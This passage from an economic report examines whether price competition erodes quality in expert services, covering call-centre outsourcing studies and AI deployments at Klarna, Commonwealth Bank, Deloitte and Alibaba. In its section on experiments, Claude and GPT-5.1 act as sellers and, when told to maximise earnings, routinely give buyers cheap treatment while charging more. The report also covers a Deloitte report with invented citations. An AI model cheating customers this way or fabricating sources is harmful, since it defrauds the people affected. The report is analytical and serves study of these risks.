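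Field evidence on competition is mixed. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* uses a German motoring association's tests of garages and finds that stronger competition reduces the incentive to cheat. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* describes two studies of medical care with conflicting results. In Taiwan, unnecessary treatment fell as the number of doctors in a specialty grew. In Japan, hospitals ordered more MRI scans when more of their neighbours owned scanners, because they still had to pay for their own machines. The Japanese case involves overtreatment, and AI suppliers with expensive data centres to pay for may face similar pressure to sell customers more computing than they need.

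### Language models as sellers

Erlei ran the same kind of market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, playing some or all of the traders. Each market lasted one round. Other models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had trouble following the rules.

When Claude played both buyers and sellers, every buyer bought with liability and none bought without it, whether or not buyers could verify the treatment. Without liability, prices were too high for a buyer who expected to be cheated, as the model playing the buyers seemed to. Sellers instructed to be fair or to maximise the two sides' combined earnings would mostly have treated buyers honestly without safeguards, but buyers could not see those instructions. Sellers with no stated goal were often dishonest, and those instructed to maximise their own earnings almost always were.

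Erlei then recruited people online as buyers and compared human sellers with Claude, which now had instructions to earn as much as possible for a human owner. Without safeguards, 66 per cent of buyers bought from human sellers, but only 44 to 50 per cent bought from the model. The model gave every customer the cheap treatment, while most human sellers were honest. Total earnings were 61 per cent of the maximum with human sellers and more than 20 percentage points lower with the model. (This is a simpler measure of efficiency than the one Dulleck and colleagues used, so the percentages are not comparable.)

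The sellers' owners still gained from using the model. Without safeguards, four human sellers earned 3.2 points between them, and the model raised this by between 1.2 and 6.0 points, depending on whether it had seen data from earlier markets. The four buyers lost between 4.5 and 8.9 points from a starting level of 7.4. With liability, the model did not reduce overall efficiency, but in two of the three versions it charged enough to move more than 3 points from buyers to sellers. A firm can therefore gain by automating an expert service even when its customers lose more than it gains. However, the result depends on the instruction to act selfishly, and an owner in a one-round market has no reputation to protect.

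In a further experiment, human sellers could decide whether to hand their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. When they could also choose Claude's goal, slightly more than half picked one that took the buyer's earnings into account. The most popular goals were to maximise the seller's own earnings and to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller.

Buyers' choices depended on whether they could see the models' goals. Without safeguards, the selfish model posted prices of 3 and 5, while the model that maximised combined earnings posted 4 and 8. When the goals were hidden, 53 per cent of buyers chose a selfish model and 20 per cent chose one that maximised combined earnings. When the goals were visible, these shares changed to 11 and 58 per cent, and total earnings rose from 52 to 74 per cent of the maximum. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a careless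 seller undercutting a careful one, and it also shows competition working in buyers' favour once they could tell the two apart.

The displayed goals were always true, however. Erlei warns that without regulation such disclosures would probably be unreliable, because a selfish seller would claim to be generous. Liability also produced a larger gain, about 35 percentage points compared with roughly 20 for disclosure.

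### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers in 15 markets per condition. Each market ran for 16 rounds, so buyers had a chance to learn, which a single round doesn't give them. In the first rounds, prices were high and few buyers bought. Prices then dropped, and when sellers were instructed to maximise their own earnings, almost all buyers were buying from the fourth round onwards. These sellers kept undertreating nearly every big problem, and buyers kept buying as long as the price was low enough.

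Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect on honesty. Undertreatment fell from nearly 100 per cent to 87 per cent among sellers with no stated goal and stayed at 100 per cent among selfish sellers. Erlei and Meub also report that reputation raised total earnings over the 16 rounds from $234 to $322 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered them from about $244 to $155 when sellers were selfish.

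At least part of the apparent effect of reputation on those earnings must come from luck in which problems the buyers drew. If half of all problems are big and sellers undertreat 87 per cent of them, four buyers and their sellers can earn at most about $14 a round between them. But $322 over 16 rounds is about $20 a round, which is possible only if far fewer than half of the problems in those markets were big. The undertreatment rates are more reliable, and they suggest that reputation helped slightly at best.

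The GPT-5.1 buyers responded more to price than the students did. With competition but no safeguards or reputation, a student seller who had any customers served about 1.5 of the four buyers on average, while a GPT-5.1 seller with no stated goal served about 3. The GPT-5.1 buyers paid an average of 4.66 points, compared with 5.35 for the students. If firms let AI agents choose their suppliers, price competition may well increase without the agents judging quality any better. But the comparison is rough, because student sellers earned 1.6 points for staying out of the market and GPT-5.1 sellers earned nothing for doing so.

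### How well the games describe AI services

Everyone in these games knew that half of the problems were big and knew what each treatment cost the seller. Deployers choosing an AI vendor usually don't know either figure. This probably makes them easier to exploit, although the students overpaid even when they knew the odds. The students also learned after every round whether their problem was solved, so reputation should work even less well for services such as legal advice, where buyers discover mistakes late.

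The games leave out several things that restrain real firms. The students were anonymous, so they had no brand to protect, and their customers could not share their experiences with each other. The temptation to cheat was also large, since a seller who charged 8 for a big problem earned 6 by cheating and 2 by being honest. That temptation is much smaller where checking is easy.

A student who cheated gave the cheap treatment to a particular person he knew it would not help. An AI supplier that cuts its testing budget does not know which customers will suffer, or whether any will. People may find that easier to do. If so, the 27 per cent of sellers who never undertreated anyone would overstate the share of AI suppliers that would behave as well. But a decision about testing usually involves several people, and any of them can object.

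The language-model experiments also differ from the AI market in who makes the decisions. In the experiments, the model sets the prices and decides whether to cheat, while in a real AI service, managers and engineers usually decide how much to test and review, and the model produces answers without knowing what the customer paid for. The results for Claude and GPT-5.1 therefore apply most directly to AI agents that trade on a company's behalf. These results also depend heavily on one line of instructions, and newer models may behave differently.

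The size of the effects is therefore unlikely to carry over, but the benefit of liability probably will, since it appeared among students, among adults recruited online and in markets run entirely by two companies' models. The evidence that price competition itself makes sellers careless is much weaker. It consists mainly of a link between low prices and undertreatment among students, and of cheap models with selfish goals that won customers while those goals were hidden.

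## What outsourcing and offshoring did to customer service

Call centres offer a check on the laboratory results, because firms have bought customer service from outside contractors for decades. Some contractors work in the client's own country and others abroad, while some firms run their own "captive" centres. Comparing these arrangements should show whether buying on price lowered quality, and whether ownership or distance explains any differences.

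### Why firms hired outside call centres

*The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed managers of almost 2,500 call centres in 17 countries and found that labour averaged 65 per cent of total costs. *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) cites the same share from earlier research, and also cites savings of 25 to 30 per cent of total costs for firms that outsource and offshore customer service.

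Lower wages at domestic contractors cannot explain savings that large. If staff make up 65 per cent of a firm's costs, it has to cut staff costs by 38 to 46 per cent to save 25 to 30 per cent overall. According to Holman and colleagues, full-time agents in the United States typically earned $29,000 a year in in-house centres and $25,000 with contractors, only 14 per cent less. Agents at Indian contractors typically earned about $2,300. If only wages changed, a US firm that moved its calls to India would save about 60 per cent of its total costs. The reported savings are at most half that, presumably because the contractor's profit, international phone lines and extra management take up much of the difference.

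Some of the saving need not harm customers. Whitaker and colleagues point out that a contractor with several clients can keep its staff busier, because one client's work may grow while another's shrinks. In the survey by Holman and colleagues, contractors' agents typically took 80 calls a day and in-house agents took 65, but the typical call lasted about 3 minutes 20 seconds for both groups. Contractors' agents therefore spent roughly 4.4 hours a day on calls, compared with 3.6 hours for in-house agents. That left them less idle time, and perhaps less time for follow-up work, but they apparently did not hurry callers off the phone.

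### What contractors cut

A contractor that competes on price has to make most of its savings on payroll. If it bids 10 per cent less and its other costs and profit stay the same, its staff costs per call must fall by about 15 per cent. Holman and colleagues add that contractors do not know when they will win or lose a contract, so they rely more on part-time and temporary workers. Clients have little direct control over the work and often insist on contracts that set out procedures in great detail, which leaves agents less room for judgement.

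| Holman and colleagues' survey | In-house centres | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 20 days | 14 days |
| Time until a new agent is fully competent | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Centres that give agents little discretion | 35% | 48% |
| Typical frequency of performance monitoring | Monthly | Weekly |
| Staff turnover per year | 19% | 25% |
| Calls answered within the target time | 85% | 90% |

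Contractors did better on speed of answer, which a client can measure easily and cheaply, but worse on training and experience, whose effects are harder to measure, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of effort would predict.

Contractors save more by paying low wages than they lose through higher turnover. Holman and colleagues estimate that replacing an agent costs three to four months' pay, including the new agent's slower work. Six extra departures a year for every 100 agents therefore cost at most about 2 per cent of the payroll, while contractors' wages were about 15 per cent lower. The calculation leaves out the worse service callers get from agents in their first weeks on the job.

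The comparison overstates how much contractors cut, because they often did simpler work. Their training was 30 per cent shorter, but their new agents also became competent in 30 per cent less time. Of the contractors' centres, 41 per cent mainly made outgoing calls, many of them sales calls, compared with 12 per cent of in-house centres.

American data show the same difficulty. *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2004) surveyed 472 centres. New hires got 2.4 weeks of training at contractors and 4.2 weeks in the average centre, and annual turnover was 51 per cent at contractors compared with 33 per cent overall. But centres in the retail industry also gave only 2.4 weeks of training, had turnover of 47 per cent and paid slightly less than contractors did, so a call centre can evidently have little training and high turnover without being outsourced.

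In *Ownership Status Matters* (2006), Batt and the same co-authors compared in-house centres, American contractors and Indian centres. Indian agents had more formal education than those at American contractors and were less likely to quit, but their managers monitored them more closely and allowed them less discretion. An American client that switched from a domestic contractor to an Indian one may therefore have got better-educated and more experienced agents for less money. The paper does not establish whether contractors managed staff differently because the work was simpler or because they had chosen to compete on cost.

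The monitoring figures count against the simple theory that price competition makes sellers check their work less. Contractors monitored their agents more often than in-house centres did, and Holman and colleagues attribute this to clients who insisted on it as a form of quality control. Clients that could not watch the work themselves therefore had their suppliers do it. Contractors saved money on agents' skills instead. The monitoring may also have driven staff away, since centres that gave agents little discretion and monitored them often typically lost 36 per cent of their staff each year, compared with 9 per cent at centres with high discretion and little monitoring.

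### Whether customers noticed

Less training and more turnover matter to callers only if the service gets worse. Whitaker and colleagues looked for an effect in the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which scores each firm from 0 to 100 using telephone interviews with about 250 of its customers every year. American firms do not have to report what work they send abroad, so Whitaker screened 60,000 to 70,000 news articles and closely read 1,500 to 2,000 of them. For each year from 1998 to 2006, he recorded whether a firm used a foreign contractor, a domestic contractor or its own centre abroad for customer service.

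The sample contains 150 North American firms and business units, with 1,145 yearly observations. The statistical model controls for firm size, industry concentration, the general rise in scores over the period and the difference between manufacturers and service firms. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors Whitaker and colleagues report.

| Who answered customers | Firms that used it | Change in satisfaction | 95% range |
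|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign contractor | 32 | −1.25 points | −2.0 to −0.5 |
| Domestic contractor | 51 | −0.62 points | −1.4 to +0.1 |
| Captive centre abroad | 4 | +0.09 points | −1.7 to +1.9 |

The fall of 1.25 points is statistically significant but small compared with the average score of about 75 and the 8.6-point gap between manufacturers and service firms, which scored lower. The fall for domestic contractors is only weakly significant, because chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

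### Ownership or distance

Whitaker and colleagues conclude that whether a company keeps customer service in-house probably matters more than which country the work is done in. Satisfaction was lower with contractors both at home and abroad, while company-owned centres abroad showed no significant effect. They suggest that a contractor's agents may not fully understand the client's products. They also describe a problem that other researchers have called "replicate fade", in which skilled staff train at the client's headquarters and then train colleagues abroad, who train others in turn. The agents who answer the phones may be much less skilled than the staff who trained at headquarters.

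The data are too limited to establish this. Only four firms had a captive centre for customer service, and the range for captive centres easily includes a fall as large as the one for foreign contractors. Among manufacturers, captive centres were associated with a significant fall of about 1.5 points in customers' ratings of product quality. This is larger than the 0.9-point fall for foreign contractors, whereas the ownership explanation predicts a smaller one.

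Distance may matter as well. The estimated fall is twice as large for foreign contractors as for domestic ones, although that gap could also be due to chance. The results are consistent with an effect of ownership, distance or both.

The news reports are another source of error. Whitaker and colleagues asked an Indian trade association which of the firms were sending work to India in the summer of 2005, and its answers agreed with the news coding 80 per cent of the time. Random coding mistakes would normally make an effect look smaller than it is. But journalists may be more likely to write about a foreign call centre when customers are complaining, which would make the effect look larger. The coding also does not distinguish a firm that sent a few calls abroad from one that sent them all, and it counts outsourcing as continuing until an article or a contract's end date indicated otherwise.

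Firms chose whether to outsource, so the fall may have other causes. A company in financial trouble might move its calls to a cheap contractor and cut the quality of its products in the same year. Whitaker and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that lasting differences between firms are unrelated to the choice to outsource. They tested this assumption and found no evidence against it, but the test would not detect a company that was getting worse as it outsourced.

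Splitting the sample shows that the estimates are fragile. For domestic contractors, the fall is 2.4 points in 1998–2002 and 1.3 points in 2003–2006, both much larger than the 0.62 points for the whole period. For foreign contractors, the effect is not significant in either half alone, perhaps because only six firms had started using them by the end of 2002.

The fall associated with foreign contractors was 1.66 points among manufacturers and a statistically insignificant 0.60 points among service firms. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers' customers have less patience because they usually call when something has broken, whereas a bank's customers are getting the service itself when they call. This is plausible, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The estimates also don't show that service firms' customers lost nothing, especially since domestic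 contractors were associated with a weakly significant fall of about 1 point among those firms.

### What callers' ratings measure

Surveys of callers suggest much larger effects than surveys of all customers. CFI Group, a consultancy founded by Whitaker's co-author Claes Fornell, sells research on customer satisfaction. In 2007 it published a survey of call-centre customers in six industries. According to Retail IT Insights' *Issue Resolution And Offshoring Have Major Impact On Customer Satisfaction* (2007), callers who thought the centre was outside the United States rated the experience 26 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who thought it was inside.

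This can be consistent with a fall of only 1.25 points in the other study, which measured satisfaction with the firm's whole product or service. Many of its interviewees had presumably not called customer service. If 5 per cent of a firm's customers became 26 points less satisfied, its average score would fall by 1.3 points. A company-wide score can therefore change little even when the minority who needed help had a bad experience.

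However, CFI Group's comparison is based on where callers thought the centre was, not where it actually was. Callers may have guessed that the agent was abroad because the service was poor, or in their own country because their problem was solved, so the 26-point gap probably overstates the effect of location.

The share of problems solved is a better measure, because callers can often see for themselves whether a problem was solved. Almost a fifth of the callers hung up with their problem unresolved, as did close to a quarter of those calling about personal computers. Callers reported that agents who spoke clearly solved 88 per cent of problems, while agents with poor communication skills solved 45 per cent. Sheri Teodoru, who wrote the study, concluded that foreign agents were less able to solve problems because they communicated less well. Some of the link may run the other way, since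 callers whose problems went unsolved may have judged the agent's speech more harshly.

Of the callers with unresolved problems, 43 per cent said they would definitely take their business elsewhere and another 25 per cent were unsure. But customers often do not act on such statements. Whitaker and colleagues cite research in which 81 per cent of customers disapproved of firms that sent customer service abroad, while only 16 per cent were boycotting one.

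Ratings also reflect what callers think of foreign agents in general. *Offshore outsourcing of customer services* (Sharma, 2012) surveyed 548 customers of an American financial company just after they had dealt with an agent in India. Customers with a stronger preference for their own country gave lower ratings for both service quality and satisfaction. An earlier survey of 285 American shoppers, *Exploring customer reactions to offshore call centers* (Sharma, Mathur and Dhawan, 2009), found that better service raised satisfaction less among people who disliked offshore centres.

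Neither survey shows that the complaints were baseless. Whitaker and colleagues also cite a finding that callers do not automatically assume an agent with an accent is incompetent. But prejudice probably explains part of the lower satisfaction with foreign contractors. It cannot explain the fall in satisfaction with domestic ones, so that result, though weaker, may be better evidence about the quality of the work.

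Satisfaction scores tend to understate the quality of foreign agents whom callers dislike, but they also tend to overstate the quality of any agent whose mistakes callers cannot see. For example, a caller who receives a confident wrong answer about a refund may give the agent full marks.

### Bringing the work home

If outsourcing had badly damaged service, clients should have reversed it once they found out. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) claims that some businesses moved call centres back to the United States to make customers happier, but it names none of them and adds that many others still use centres abroad.

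On 28 October 2026, the telephone company AT&T announced that it would return customer service for home internet, home phone and postpaid mobile customers to its own US-based employees by the end of 2027 (Keith, 2026, *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027*). The company presented the move as a way to hire more Americans without four-year degrees and to rely less on contractors. Many of the new jobs will be full-time union positions.

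These reasons do not include poor service by the contractors, although a company would gain little by announcing that. Political pressure may be another reason. In March 2026 the FCC had proposed to limit the share of customer calls that phone, cable and satellite companies handle abroad, and to let customers ask for a transfer to an American centre. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that it was "time for this offshoring to end". AT&T is changing the owner and the country of its call centres at the same time, so even a clear improvement in service would not show which change caused it.

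The FCC's evidence that foreign call centres give worse service is weak. The agency relies largely on individual complaints and articles from trade websites. It also cites low satisfaction with the call centres of phone, cable and internet companies, but those figures do not separate foreign centres from domestic ones.

The FCC's evidence on data security is stronger. In a 2015 case against AT&T, the FCC found that call-centre staff in three foreign countries had looked up and sold customer information needed to unlock stolen phones. A customer could have had a helpful call with one of these agents without noticing the theft. The FCC also cites a 2024 settlement with AT&T, which had put data-protection terms in a contract but had not made sure that the contractor followed them. Domestic employees can steal data too, and the FCC does not compare how often domestic and foreign staff do so.

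### A decline that clients could afford

The record suggests that quality declined modestly rather than collapsed, and that clients accepted the decline because the service was cheaper. The best estimate of the loss is about one point in a hundred, and firms kept moving calls to contractors throughout the period in which it appeared. HRM Guide, a personnel management website, quotes Batt's view that companies keep shifting customers to call centres because they are so cost efficient, even though consumers are least satisfied with them. She was talking about call centres in general, but the same trade-off applies to outsourcing them.

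By a rough calculation, a client might accept lower customer satisfaction because outsourcing saves more than it loses. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion spends $200 million a year on customer service. Saving 25 per cent of that is $50 million a year, which is worth about $500 million today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. The University of Michigan's *Offshoring*, a press release about an earlier version of the Whitaker study, cites research that links an average decline in the satisfaction index to a loss of 1 to 5 per cent of a firm's market value, or $100 million to $500 million for this firm. Its owners would probably gain from outsourcing and would at worst break even. A firm of the same value that spent a fifth as much on customer service would save only $100 million in today's money and could easily lose overall.

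The callers did not make this choice, and they may not have shared in the saving. Whitaker and colleagues note that credit-card rewards and frequent-flyer miles keep customers from leaving after poor service. They also cite research in which the most hostile customers tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and suggest that large firms may give these customers less attention if they are not target customers. When customers stay despite poor service, a client can know that its service has become worse and still have no reason to improve it. This problem differs from hidden quality in that better information for the client would not solve it.

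None of these studies checked whether the agents' answers were right, so it is much harder to judge how much harm the scores missed. Leaving out that check hardly matters for a broken internet connection, but it matters when an agent with two weeks of training wrongly tells a policyholder that her insurance does not cover a claim. If she believes the agent, she will not call back, and the insurer will record a short call and a closed case.

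## Are firms replacing staff with AI they have not checked?

Some firms that used contractors for customer service now use AI for part of it, and a few have publicly changed their approach. Accounts of these cases often treat three separate questions as one: whether the firm wanted to save money, whether it checked the system adequately, and whether the service got worse. A firm that wants to save money can still test carefully, and it may accept slightly worse service from a well-tested system because the system is cheap.

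### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Klarna announced that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*). It also said that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent. Klarna had faced steep losses a year earlier, and Fortune (2024) reported that it expected a $40 million gain from the assistant and was considering a stock-market listing.

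The comparison with human agents is skewed in favour of Klarna's assistant because it passes on the questions it cannot answer, leaving human agents with a harder mix of questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly sent him to a person. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he called it "underwhelming" but praised it for not making things up.

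In December 2024, Klarna said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a person. The change was smaller than the headlines implied. The recruitment pilot started with two agents, Klarna's AI assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

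Siemiatkowski's statement largely settles the question of motive but is less clear about what got worse. He also talked about investing in human support, and according to the trade publication CX Dive, one aim of the pilot was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna was using. Some of the low quality he had in mind may therefore have come from cheap contractors. But Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained that the assistant's answers were generic and that they could not get help with complicated questions.

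Klarna's own figures show no decline in service quality, but they are limited. In May 2025 the company said that response times had improved by 82 per cent since launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. It may have been repeating its first-month results, because the 2024 announcement also gave 25 per cent for repeat issues and reported a fall from 11 minutes to 2, which is 82 per cent. In November 2025 Klarna again reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

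By then Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive pointed out that customer service and operations still cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But the number of active customers had grown by 32 per cent, so the cost per customer fell by about 10 per cent, from 49 to 44 cents.

In early 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount was 49 per cent lower than at the end of 2022 while revenue had roughly doubled, and it credited AI. It had 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), about 7 per cent more than a year before. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers, but few had a recent reason to, since the first-month figures imply about 3.5 million chats a month among 150 million customers, or one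 chat per customer every three and a half years.

None of these numbers measures how thoroughly Klarna tested the assistant before launch or how often its answers were wrong. The case is still good evidence that cost drove a deployment, and fair evidence that some customers got worse service.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. A new voice bot on the bank's enquiry line was to replace 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot was already reducing the number of calls that reached staff. Staff said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

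The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the 45 roles redundant. It also conceded that workloads had risen and that it had underestimated how many people it needed (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge*, 2025). The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, apologised and let the affected staff choose whether to stay.

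The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs with AI chatbot* quotes the union calling the plan "a cynical cost-cutting exercise". Saving money was presumably at least part of the reason for the cuts. But the bank's mistake was its workload forecast, which it could have checked against its own phone records, and the dispute was not about whether the bot answered callers correctly. Nobody had hidden anything from the bank, so haste or honest misjudgement explains the case better than an inability to verify the bot's quality. A staff shortage also becomes obvious within weeks, and these employees had a strong reason to point it out.

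### Deloitte Australia

The consultancy Deloitte used AI to produce a report with errors that its client could not easily see. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review a system for enforcing welfare rules. The department published the report in July 2025. It cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported.

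Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media. The department, DEWR, had already paid for the report and published it when it learned about the problem from someone outside the department. Correspondence that DEWR published includes a journalist's enquiry about an academic's concerns, which a senior official forwarded to Deloitte, asking for an answer by the end of the day.

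Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, according to CFO Dive. It accepted that some footnotes and references were wrong but stood by the substance of the review (Malay Mail, 2025). The substance may be sound, since a false reference does not make a conclusion false. But a client that cannot judge the analysis has to rely partly on signs of care such as references.

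Of these three cases, Deloitte's is the clearest example of inadequate checking. Checking 100 references at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours and, at A$200 an hour, cost less than A$1,700, a small fraction of the refund. The evidence that price pressure caused the errors is much weaker. The fee was not obviously low, and a junior consultant's haste would explain the errors just as well as the firm's trying to undercut its rivals.

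### How many firms have cut staff

Three cases that made the news cannot show how common such decisions are. The research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service, and Gibson (2026) reported the results in November in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*. Only 21 per cent said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months. If all the organisations surveyed were the same size, these cuts would amount to about 3.5 per cent of their combined agents.

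The share that had cut staff barely changed in a year. Gartner (2025) had found 20 per cent in a survey of 321 service leaders in October 2025, but over 80 per cent expected to have fewer agents within 18 months, mainly by not replacing people who left, pausing hiring or laying people off. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that 91 per cent were under pressure from their executives to introduce AI. Some firms did make deep cuts, such as the software company Salesforce, which reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CX Dive.

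In the 2026 survey, 7 per cent of all respondents had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11 per cent planned to. If every organisation that rehired had made its cuts because of AI, then a third of the organisations that cut staff because of AI had rehired. The true share may be lower, because the reported figure covers "previous reductions" in general. Gartner treats the result as early support for its forecast that half of the firms that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, though firms also rehire when business grows.

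Staff numbers are an indirect measure of checking, because a firm can keep all its human agents and still launch a badly tested chatbot. The timing of the cuts is more informative. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. A firm that does this has not waited for evidence from a trial, and it may also be dismissing the people best able to review the AI's work.

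### What hospitals test

Hospitals provide more direct evidence, because the American Hospital Association asks them whether they evaluate the predictive models they use, such as those that estimate which patients are likely to fall or develop sepsis. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,562 hospitals, about three-quarters of which used such models.

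| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Did not know who had developed their models | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In 2024, 58.1 per cent also monitored models after introducing them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks about evaluation on the hospital's own data, so a hospital that skipped this may have relied on the developer's tests. Between 70 and 80 per cent of hospitals had models from the supplier of their patient-records software. Relying on the supplier's tests avoids repeating the same work in thousands of hospitals, but a model that predicts well for one hospital's patients may do worse for another's.

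Close to three in ten hospitals therefore used models that they had mostly not tested for accuracy on their own patients. That seems like a lot for tools that help decide who gets attention. But most hospitals did test, and the share rose, even though patients can hardly ever tell whether their hospital tests its models. If sellers did only what buyers can see, there would be almost no testing. Professional norms or fear of lawsuits might explain the testing, but the survey cannot separate the two. Hospitals also report on themselves, usually through their chief information officer, who may overstate how much they test.

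The results may not carry over to newer systems or to other industries. The evaluation rates in the table cover only predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. About a third had a chatbot for patients, and 42 per cent used AI to write messages to them. Richwine and colleagues expect the speed of adoption to make it difficult to establish good practice and effective governance. Two-thirds of the hospitals in the 2025 survey were non-profit, so they probably face less pressure to compete on cost than a call-centre contractor does.

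### When AI helps a human agent

The best-known field study of AI in customer service, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), found mostly positive effects. It followed 5,172 support agents while their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that customers' messages also became more positive in tone.

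This is strong evidence that firms can save money with AI without making service worse. But the agents read each suggestion and could ignore it, so the firm in the study still had a human review every answer.

The same review describes a telemarketing experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 sales agents. The benefits went mainly to the skilled agents, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. How a firm divides work between people and AI may matter as much as the model's quality.

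### When AI answers by itself

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested a use of AI closer to replacing staff on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Alibaba randomly divided 647 service workers into two groups. In one, an AI system answered standard questions while the workers supervised it, took over when necessary and handled all other questions. In the other, people answered everything. About 6 per cent of the experiment's 680,676 chats were standard enough for the AI.

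On those standard questions, chats in the AI group were 16.8 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change. Ratings on the other questions were 0.09 points higher because the workers had more attention to spare. Across all chats, service was 3.2 per cent faster, with no clear change in quality.

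The AI started 11,069 chats, and a person took over nearly two-thirds of them. Wang and colleagues compared both the chats that people took over and those the AI handled alone with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

| What happened in the chat | Share | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
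| Person took over after the software flagged a technical limit | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Person chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Person took over after the software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

The comparison for frustrated customers is probably unfair to the AI, because the software picked out chats that were already going badly and the human chats were not selected that way. The result in the first row is more striking for the same reason. The AI finished those chats alone and the software had flagged no problem in them, yet customers still rated them much lower. By a rough calculation, they account for two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings.

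Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's manner, because repeat contacts did not increase. This is plausible, but customers who believe a wrong answer do not get back in touch either. The experiment measured speed, satisfaction and repeat contacts, none of which tests whether the answers were correct.

Human supervision also worked less well than hoped. When workers took over from the AI after the software detected frustration, they sent fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these chats seemed beyond rescue to the workers. Pay may be another reason. Alibaba paid for the standard chats by number alone but added a quality bonus for the rest, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that workers will put their effort into the work that earns the bonus.

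Alibaba deployed its AI more carefully than the pessimistic theory suggests. It ran a randomised trial, kept people in charge of every chat and limited the AI to standard questions. But it gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, when the seven-day count of returning customers was still incomplete for the last week of chats, so it can hardly have based that decision on the full results.

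### Compared with people

Human service is far from perfect. In the Alibaba data, 43 per cent of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week, and people handled more than 98 per cent of those chats. A repeat contact doesn't always mean the first answer was bad, as some customers only want to know when their refund will arrive. Judged by repeat contacts, a chatbot that failed to settle 40 per cent of problems would do slightly better than Alibaba's staff, even though that failure rate would sound scandalous.

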